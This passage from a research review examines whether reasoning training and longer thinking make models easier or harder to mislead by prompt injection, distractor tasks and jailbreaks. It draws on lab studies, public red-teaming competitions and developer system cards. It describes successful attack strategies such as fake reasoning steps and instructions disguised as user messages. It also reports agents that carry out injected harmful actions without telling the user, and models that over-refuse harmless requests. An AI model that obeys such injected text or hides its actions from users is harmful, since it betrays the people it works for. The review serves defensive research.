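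The experiments also can't show what reasoning training did to a model, because they compare the model only with itself. Training might make it easier to mislead when it thinks briefly and harder when it thinks for a long time. But a model usually needs reasoning training before it can make good use of 16,000 tokens of thinking. If the extra thinking protects the model, that protection is a benefit of the training and should be weighed against any harm the training does.

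### Where more thinking did not help

Requests for harmful content gave mixed results. Zaremba and colleagues had their automated attacker rephrase forbidden requests until o1 answered, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. The scoring may explain much of this, because the automatic grader could count a harmless answer as a success for the attacker. For example, a request for help with plagiarism breaks the rules, but it could be rephrased as a question about how people got away with plagiarism in the past, which may be allowed and can be answered harmlessly in general terms. Wu and colleagues also found no clear change with more thinking. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever its thinking budget.

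More thinking seemed to help against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview produce forbidden content at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tested each level with the successful prompts from the other four.

| Level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
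| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the number did not rise steadily in between. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between the middle levels probably mean little.

More thinking can also make an attack more successful at first. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of thinking. Its success rate rose as thinking increased, then fell towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first lacked the computation to do what the attacker wanted. To give seven times the correct answer, a model has to solve the problem and then multiply. A model that can't do what an attacker wants can therefore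 appear robust, and better reasoning may at first make it easier to mislead.

Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases, at every requested level of thinking except the lowest. In some of these long cases, the model seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. This doesn't contradict the main result, because the cases that provoke very long reasoning may be harder, or the attack may have caused both the length and the failure. But a long chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the model has used it well. Attackers can take advantage of this by getting a model to think too little, to spend its effort on something irrelevant, or, as in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), to accept text that imitates reasoning, though the effect depends on the model.

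Extra thinking helped least with images altered to fool a model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a version of o1 that can process images misidentified 46% of one set of altered pictures, and still misidentified 39% at the highest level of thinking shown. They propose that thinking helps only if training has already prepared the model to make sense of the altered input.

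To test this, they compared three related models with low, medium and high resistance to altered images, and told each to ignore text inside a picture. The instruction made the most resistant model much harder to attack, made no clear difference to the middle one, and if anything made the weakest one easier to attack. In a reasoning model built on GPT-OSS-20B, longer thinking brought little benefit until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. Text attacks may work differently, since a model can usually read a planted rule easily. But if the idea holds for text, thinking would add to the resistance a model gained from training and could not replace it.

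### Mentioning an instruction and acting on it

When Wu and colleagues scored the models' reasoning separately from their answers, the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate R1. Its reasoning was free of the injected content about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. With more thinking, secrets also appeared in its reasoning far more often, and the models' scores on harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law, meaning that more computation makes the result worse.

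They explain it with a simple piece of probability. Suppose that at each token there is a chance of at least $p$ that the model writes something it should not, given that it hasn't done so yet. Then the chance that it has done so within $L$ tokens satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{at least one slip in } L \text{ tokens})\;\ge\;1-(1-p)^L$$

because $(1-p)^L$ is the largest possible chance of getting through all $L$ tokens without a slip. If $p$ is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. However small $p$ is, the bound approaches 100% as the reasoning gets longer.

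The chance of at least one slip can never fall as the reasoning gets longer, because a slip in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. But the argument that this chance approaches certainty assumes that the risk per token never drops below some fixed $p$. If that risk starts at 0.0001 and halves every 1,000 tokens, the chance of a slip never exceeds about 13%, however long the model thinks. The risk could fall like this if the model identifies early on which text to ignore and then concentrates on its task.

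The results for R1-Qwen-14B also fit poorly with a constant risk per token. A failure rate of 10% in the first 100 tokens implies a risk of about 0.001 per token. At that rate, only 19% of reasoning traces would still be clean after 1,600 tokens, and almost none after 16,000. If just under 20% were still clean at 16,000 tokens, the average risk after the first 100 tokens must have been about a tenth of the initial risk. A higher risk at the start would make sense, because models often begin by going over everything in the prompt.

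More importantly, the score counts content that appears in the reasoning, whatever the model does with it. A model that writes "the text also asks what books are made of, and the answer is paper, but I should only explain the law" fails this test, even though it has handled the prompt correctly. Zaremba and colleagues print such an example, in which o1 discusses the planted answer of 42 at some length, notes that it should ignore the passage, and does the multiplication correctly. A model generally has to identify an instruction to resist it deliberately, and this test counts doing so in writing as a failure. Wu and colleagues themselves regard the result as less of a practical concern for prompt injection, since an attacker normally wants to change the final answer.

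If a model's reasoning includes secrets or dangerous information, an attacker who can read it can do harm even when the final answer leaves them out. Some developers show users the full reasoning, and hiding it does not always work. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

The distinction also no longer holds when a model can act while it reasons. An agent that sends an email before it has finished thinking cannot take it back, so a single unsafe action can cause harm. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools while reasoning. For Phi-4-reasoning, the share of cases without an unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. However, the model had no real tools and had not been trained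 to use them this way. A budget of 100 tokens also leaves little room to write any call, so the 100% score may show only that the model ran out of space.

### When an agent decides to obey

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, examined what happens between when an agent reads an injected instruction and when it acts on it. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. They ran an agent until it first read the instruction, then repeated the rest of the task several times from that point. If the agent always obeys from some starting points and never from others, then whether it obeys is already fixed once it has read the instruction. If its behaviour varies between repetitions from the same point, the outcome must be determined later.

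They measure this with the share of the variation that lies between starting points:

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_s\,[\,p(s)\,]}{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point $s$, and $\bar y$ is its overall rate of obeying. If an agent obeys 98% of the time from half the starting points and 2% of the time from the rest, its overall rate is 50% and $V$ is 0.92. If the two rates are 90% and 10%, the overall rate is still 50%, but $V$ is 0.64. $V$ is 0 when the rate is the same from every starting point.

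For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with thinking on. The share of starting points from which the agent sometimes obeyed and sometimes didn't rose from 7% to 28%. Thinking therefore gave the agent a chance to change its decision. The decision formed gradually. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled about a third of what was still undecided when the agent read the instruction, and the first 70% about three-fifths. An agent may therefore still obey an injected instruction after noticing it early on, or refuse after seeming inclined to obey.

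This chance helps some models and hurts others. Turning thinking on made attacks less successful against Qwen3 but more successful against Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model that NVIDIA had trained to reason. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that thinking also made attacks on Qwen-Flash more successful in nearly every setting, and suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out injected goals but no better at spotting them.

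These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that thinking protects models. One difference from the o1 experiments is that the main attack in AgentDojo makes the injected instruction look like a message from the user. No marker separates what the agent should obey from what it should ignore, so it has to work out who wrote an instruction before it can apply any rule. If it gets this wrong, more reasoning may only help it carry out the attacker's instruction more competently. This would explain the pattern, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models the same attacks with and without clear markers.

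Thinking also makes agents less predictable, which makes attacks harder to measure. Two runs of the same task gave the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases with thinking off, but in only 65% to 94% with thinking on. Most benchmarks run each task once, but Jia and colleagues estimate that for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, it takes 3 to 11 runs on three of the four sets of tasks to tell with 90% confidence whether the agent usually obeys.

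Part of the decision forms while the agent is thinking, so a safeguard that monitors the reasoning has time to intervene. But Jia and colleagues found that monitors based on cheaper models missed much of what the agent had already decided in its reasoning, while those based on stronger models came close to the best possible performance. A company would therefore have to pay for a capable second model to monitor the first.

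### Distraction by irrelevant material

Longer thinking can also give a model more time to consider irrelevant information. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models trivial counting questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Between the list of fruit and the question, they inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code.

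Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it thought little or not at all. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The model often reached the simple answer partway through its reasoning and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently to use all the information in the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the probability statements and generally improved with the code when the model was told to think more.

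Gema and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question five times. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The length need not have caused the mistakes, since a model may write more because it is confused. When they instead set the amount of thinking through the prompt, as in the main tests of Claude, R1 showed no such fall.

The researchers also designed these tasks to find cases where thinking does harm. On several standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant sentences added, models stayed highly accurate however long they thought. So the results show that longer thinking can hurt, but not how often it hurts in normal use. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning after they could have given the right answer, which can waste effort or make the final answer worse.

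In another experiment, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One question gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to solve the famous puzzle instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant statements tended to make them *more* accurate, especially o3, because it made the puzzle harder to recognise. Similarly, in the infertile rabbits problem, a reasoning model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the unusual one it was given. In both cases the model relies too heavily on familiar patterns, and extra text can make it more or less accurate.

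Longer reasoning also changed which evidence a model relied on. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, it at first relied mainly on hours of study, which is a good predictor. With more thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades much less well. Showing it examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. An attacker who plants a plausible but false rule is counting on a similar mistake, and the result suggests that models resist such a rule better when they have reliable evidence to check it against.

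None of this material contained instructions. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* inserted unrelated mathematics, coding or logic tasks with an instruction to do them. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.2% to under 1% with every kind of task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason doesn't by itself determine how badly a model does. The difficulty of the inserted task made little consistent difference, and simple arithmetic could lower accuracy as much as a competition problem.

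The experiment only weakly supports the idea that these attacks exploit reasoning in particular. Ordinary injected instructions, with no task to reason about, also reduced R1's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions to below 1%. But on a test of following detailed instructions, an inserted coding task reduced R1's accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary injections. The coding task may have left R1 less attention for the original task, or R1 may have generated so much text that it never returned to it.

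The same experiments show that an attack can stay hidden from the user. In 75% of the answers where R1 was distracted, it worked on the inserted task in its reasoning but left no trace of that task in its final answer. The share was 36% for Qwen3-4B and 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In these cases the model had abandoned or neglected its own task, so it had done more than harmlessly notice the inserted one.

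Until the researchers clear up a contradiction between the paper's text and its results table, the comparison of OLMo 2 before and after RLVR is weak evidence that RLVR makes models easier to distract. According to the text, RLVR had this effect, but in the table the RLVR version is more accurate in every test with a distractor and less accurate without one. The numbers would agree with the text if someone had swapped the column headings by mistake.

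### Reasoning models against ordinary models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compares three pairs of similar models, one with reasoning training and one without, using 35 attacks of seven kinds. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The results vary far more by kind of attack than this small difference suggests.

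| Kind of attack | Number of attacks | Ordinary models (%) | Reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Optimised text added to the end of a request | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Codes that interfere with a computer terminal | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Injected instructions | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 |
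| Harmful scripts for web pages | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 |

The reasoning models did worse on four kinds of attack and better on three. The overall average favours them partly because the number of attacks varies by kind. Almost half of the attacks are role-play jailbreaks, while the two kinds on which reasoning models did much worse have only one attack each. Counting every kind equally reverses the result, with averages of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

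The largest differences also come from few attempts and vary between pairs. The automated search for a jailbreak succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against DeepSeek-R1. In the Llama pair, it succeeded more often against the ordinary model (48.1%) than against the reasoning model (25.9%). All the rates for this attack are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from only a few dozen attempts.

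The pairs are not well matched. The two DeepSeek models are the closest pair, with the same size and design. But Krishna and colleagues also compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a Qwen model specialised in programming, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama with a 49-billion-parameter reasoning version from NVIDIA. Differences in specialisation, size or developer, rather than reasoning, could therefore explain why one model in a pair refuses to write malware more often than the other.

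Most of the attacks also test whether a model will produce forbidden content. The six attacks with injected instructions are the most relevant to manipulated context, and on these the reasoning models did better by about nine points. That gain comes from the Llama and Qwen pairs, which each improved by 14 points. The best-matched pair, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, scored almost the same, at 52.0% and 52.6%. This is some evidence that reasoning training doesn't cause a large general loss of robustness, but there are too few tests to rule out a moderate one.

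### Thinking about whether to refuse

Longer thinking has had the least consistent effect on how models respond to harmful requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer a possible reason in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* In four open reasoning models, they found that the decision to refuse or comply is largely predictable before the model has written any visible reasoning.

Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse or answer a prompt, using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one prompt the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The first word itself helped little or not at all with the prediction, so the information was in the internal state. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision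 isn't necessarily a bad one, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

They then looked at whether the reasoning changes the decision. When they kept the first fifth of a model's thinking and had the model finish from there several times, the outcome was usually the same. In 15% to 34% of runs, the reasoning swung between arguments for refusing and for complying. But 71% to 92% of these swings had no detectable effect on the final response, and most happened when the outcome was already practically certain, even though the model still appeared to be weighing the request.

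Turning thinking on changed the models' usual response for at most 30% of the prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning complied with more requests, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more, including harmless ones. Thinking mostly shifted each model's balance between complying too much and refusing too much.

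Adding safety reminders to the reasoning had much the same effect. One reminder cut Olmo's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. It also made swings in the reasoning less frequent, so the added caution doesn't seem to have come from more deliberation. Ri and colleagues used models of moderate size and chose prompts that are hard to judge, so the rates would be different in ordinary use.

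These findings may not carry over to manipulated context, where the model must complete its task correctly and a refusal would be a failure. Jia and colleagues tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, on injected instructions, and found that thinking did move much of the decision into the reasoning and made attacks less successful. Thinking may help more in this setting because an injected instruction, such as one to pay a bill, can look entirely ordinary. The agent has to compare it with the user's request and consider where it came from before it can tell that anything is wrong. A request for malware looks dangerous as soon as the model has read it, so further thought may add little.

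## How the strongest models compare under attack

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, whose training stages researchers can compare. Deployed models allow a cruder test. If gains in helpfulness and reasoning always made a model easier to mislead, the models that have gained the most should do worst under attack. The evidence for this test comes from two large public competitions and from figures that developers publish about their own models.

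### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which expert attackers tried to make agents running on 22 leading models break their deployment policies. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. A model's robustness had little to do with its capability, its size or how much computation it used to answer.

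Zou and colleagues also built a benchmark from these attacks, which succeeded close to 100% of the time against every agent. A test that every model fails can't show which one is more robust, so the lack of a correlation may partly reflect how weak all the models were.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, which covered only indirect prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the attacker must make the assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it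 out of the summary. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for.

The attempts succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

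Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more capable models were, if anything, harder to attack. With only 13 models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data therefore count against a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to attack, but not against a mild one.

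Attacks often succeeded at quite different rates against models with similar ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was also the most robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. But the organisers had turned thinking off for most of the models, and only Haiku, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on. Haiku's higher rate could therefore come from its size or from its thinking, and it is similarly unclear whether thinking contributed to Gemini's last place.

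In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and gave no sign of it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 gave no sign of it in only about a quarter of those. So part of the gap in success rates between the best and worst models reflects how often they disclosed the action, rather than how often they carried it out.

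A correlation between models would also miss a weakness that they all share, and there are signs of one. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The robust models thus resist most attacks that beat the weaker ones, but the attacks that do beat them often work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a basic vulnerability in how models follow instructions. All 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so the competition can't show whether a model without that training would share it.

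### One developer's models over time

Comparing models from a single developer removes some of the differences in how they were trained. Anthropic has published more of these figures than most developers, in the system cards it releases with its models.

In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that, without safeguards, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had resisted prompt injection better than the new Opus 4. Later that year, Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a Gray Swan benchmark, but a single strong attack still succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attacks succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

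The more recent cards use a different benchmark, which grew out of the second competition. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). All the models had thinking on.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Within 1 attempt (%) | Within 15 attempts (%) |
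|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Comparisons within three model families all go against the prediction. Opus 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8, and attackers succeeded against it less than half as often. Fable 5.1 does better than Fable 5 on most tests of ability and was also much harder to attack. Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two.

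The rates for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, probably because the September benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The September figure for Opus 5 is therefore the right one to compare with Fable 5.1.

Other comparisons fit the prediction better. Fable 5 is more capable overall than Opus 5 but was somewhat easier to attack. The largest gap of this kind came from tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to break into coding agents. Its newest version succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts against Opus 5 and 19.5% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. In a browser test, attacks had a success rate of 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5.

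The coding result is hard to interpret, partly because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happened with some requests to Opus 5 but never with Sonnet 5 in the comparable test with an earlier version of Shade. Anthropic reports that the new attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself, so the older model does not explain the whole difference. The results don't show whether the rest comes from greater ability or from something else in how Anthropic trained the two models.

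Developers replace their models faster than such comparisons accumulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after the September figures, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

### The same model with and without thinking

Some tests ran the same model with thinking on and off, which isolates the effect of thinking better than any comparison between models. The table shows the share of Shade's attempts that succeeded when Anthropic's separate prompt injection filters were off.

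| Model | Test | With thinking (%) | Without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, earlier attacker | 7.03 | 17.44 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14 | 6.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, earlier attacker | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, newest attacker | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Opus 5 | Coding, newest attacker | 90.93 | 84.94 |
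| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.18 | 3.57 |

Attacks succeeded less often with thinking in five of the eight comparisons, including all those with large differences. Sonnet 5 provides the cleanest evidence in coding because no other model answered in its place. Thinking halved the newest coding attacker's success rate. The earlier attacker did slightly better against Sonnet 5 with thinking, but only by about 24 successes to 12 in 8,000 attempts.

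The two rows of coding figures for Opus 5 are less informative because they partly describe an older model, Opus 4.8, which supplied 57% of the valid answers against the earlier attacker.

The percentages also make the evidence look larger than it is. In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. At least one attempt succeeded in one scenario when Opus 5 was thinking, and in four when it was not. The success rate per attempt was about twenty times as high without thinking, but the two conditions differed by only three scenarios.

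These figures correct a mistake in earlier cards. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" when the models were thinking, because a default setting had changed. The July card gave Opus 5's rates on computer-use tasks as 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without. The model was thinking in both sets of runs, so these rates aren't evidence that thinking doesn't protect it. When Gray Swan turned thinking off, the rate was 3.57%.

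In one browser test, by contrast, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). But Anthropic ran this test in its Claude Cowork product, where thinking cannot be turned off, according to the September card, so it is unclear what the lower figure measures.

Outside Anthropic, Dziemian and colleagues tested Kimi K2 with thinking on and off, using 2,449 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model in their competition. About 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off. The thinking version might have done even better on a different set of attacks, because it was the version used in the competition and participants had designed some of these attacks to beat it.

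Like the laboratory studies of reasoning budgets, these comparisons show only that thinking usually helps, or at least does little harm, once a model has learned to reason.

### How much the rates depend on the test

The strength of the attacker can matter more than the choice of model. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5 with thinking. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker had practised on those scenarios and real attackers don't get that chance. Even so, a low success rate is evidence only about the attacks tested, and a better attacker can succeed far more often against the same model.

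Some of the apparent progress from one Claude model to the next may also come from attacks that fit the older model better, because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier models and then runs it unchanged on newer ones. Anthropic reduces this problem in the benchmark that grew out of the competitions by leaving out models that the participants had attacked directly.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance, the second figure would be about 38%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so repeated attempts at the hard ones add little. Two models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ a lot after 15 attempts, depending on whether their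 weaknesses are spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few.

The same model can also look safe in one kind of work and unsafe in another. Willison (2026) describes an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against acting on the content of emails. It withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. But when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to system card figures reported by VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures in OpenAI's own tests when attacks arrived directly in the chat and more when they arrived through tools and outside content.

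Safeguards around a model can hide its weaknesses. Anthropic's products include filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Without these filters, the newest coding attacker succeeded 90.9% of the time against Opus 5 and 19.5% against Sonnet 5. With them, the rates were 18.2% and 15.8%, which on their own would suggest that the two models were about equally robust. In the browser test, stronger safeguards reduced both models' rates to zero.

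A safeguard can also make a system weaker. The newest coding attacker had a success rate of 56.9% against Fable 5.1, but a filter passed about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came in an answer from Opus 4.8. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall rate is a poor measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance. The result on those requests may overstate that resistance, because the filter did not select requests at random and may have passed the harder attacks to Opus 4.8.

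Developers also have an interest in the results. Anthropic proposed the second competition, helped design the scenarios and publishes the figures in which its models lead. Gray Swan ran the main benchmark, which gives the figures some independence. Gray Swan tested Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but tested rival models in their public versions, which may include such protections. This would tend to favour the rivals, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

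### What targeted training hides

The most serious problem with using these figures is that outsiders don't know how much each developer has trained its models specifically against prompt injection. Willison thinks that the leading developers have put real effort into this and that it appears to be working. Gray Swan gives the developers who took part in its competition the attacks on their own models, to support research on robustness, but outsiders cannot tell which developers have trained on such attacks, or how much.

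Targeted training could hide the effect the argument predicts. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against each of two models before either has any reasoning training. One developer does a lot of reasoning training, which raises the rate to 14%, then trains against prompt injection and lowers it to 2%. The other does a little reasoning training, which raises the rate to 11%, and stops there. The first model ends up more capable and more robust, although reasoning training weakened it more. With enough developers like these, more capable models would tend to be more robust even if reasoning training weakened every model.

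The figures still count against the strongest version of the claim, that greater ability unavoidably makes a model highly vulnerable to injected instructions. Fable 5.1 is among the most capable models of 2026, yet it gave in to only 1.0% of attackers within 15 attempts. Even if this resistance came from targeted training, any weakness that the model's abilities made unavoidable must be small against attacks of that kind. It could be larger against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

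Targeted training does not guarantee robustness either. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which uses the SecAlign defence against injected commands, took part in the second competition. It was among the open models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

### Injected instructions and planted reasoning

Nearly all these tests use injected instructions, but the original argument is about planted reasoning. Developers could therefore improve their scores by training models to resist injected instructions, without making them any harder to mislead about facts.

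The second competition offers one hint about reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, and the most successful was to write fake reasoning steps and present them as the agent's own. This strategy succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% for all attacks. It was also among the three most successful strategies against each of Claude models, GPT models and open models.

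This only loosely fits the premise that models rely on text that looks like reasoning. The next two strategies, telling the agent to stop thinking critically and offering rewards or threats, did almost as well, at 4.1% and 4.0%. The fake reasoning also led to a specific harmful action, so it worked as a disguised instruction. Because most of the models had thinking turned off, Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether fake reasoning would work as well on a model that writes its own reasoning.

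Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon tested planted rules and plain demands on the same agents, and the planted rules succeeded more often. If that difference also holds for the newest models, their low attack success rates on injected instructions overstate how hard they are to mislead. Gray Swan's benchmark could test this with few changes, by replacing the injected command in each scenario with a false rule that leads to the same harmful action.

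## What research on the costs of alignment says

Liu and colleagues took the term "alignment tax" from research on a different problem, namely how much ability a model loses when developers train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. That research covers three separate drawbacks of such training, which papers often discuss together. Some of its conclusions sound like support for the claim that training makes models easier to mislead.

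The *alignment tax* is ability lost to alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model before and after alignment training, and $\Phi$ is its score on a set of general tests. A model whose score drops from 70% to 66% has a tax of four percentage points.

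The *safety tax* is reasoning lost to safety training, in a model that has already learned to reason. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it in nearly the same way, but count an improvement as a tax of zero:

$$\mathcal{T}_r=\max\{0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\}$$

$J_r$ is the average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ is the reasoning model before safety training, and $\theta$ is the same model afterwards.

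Reasoning training can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) calls this reasoning-induced misalignment.

These effects are separate from a loss of robustness to manipulated context. Researchers measure the two taxes mainly on questions that nobody has tampered with, and the loss of safety mainly on openly harmful requests. A model could therefore show neither tax and still treat every false rule in a scam email as true, or lose half its mathematical ability without becoming easier to mislead.

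### The alignment tax and its first remedies

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some general tests. They reduced these declines by continuing to train the model to predict ordinary pretraining text alongside the RLHF updates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out that this method takes more computing and requires developers to find the right mixture.

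Lin and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), which is to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

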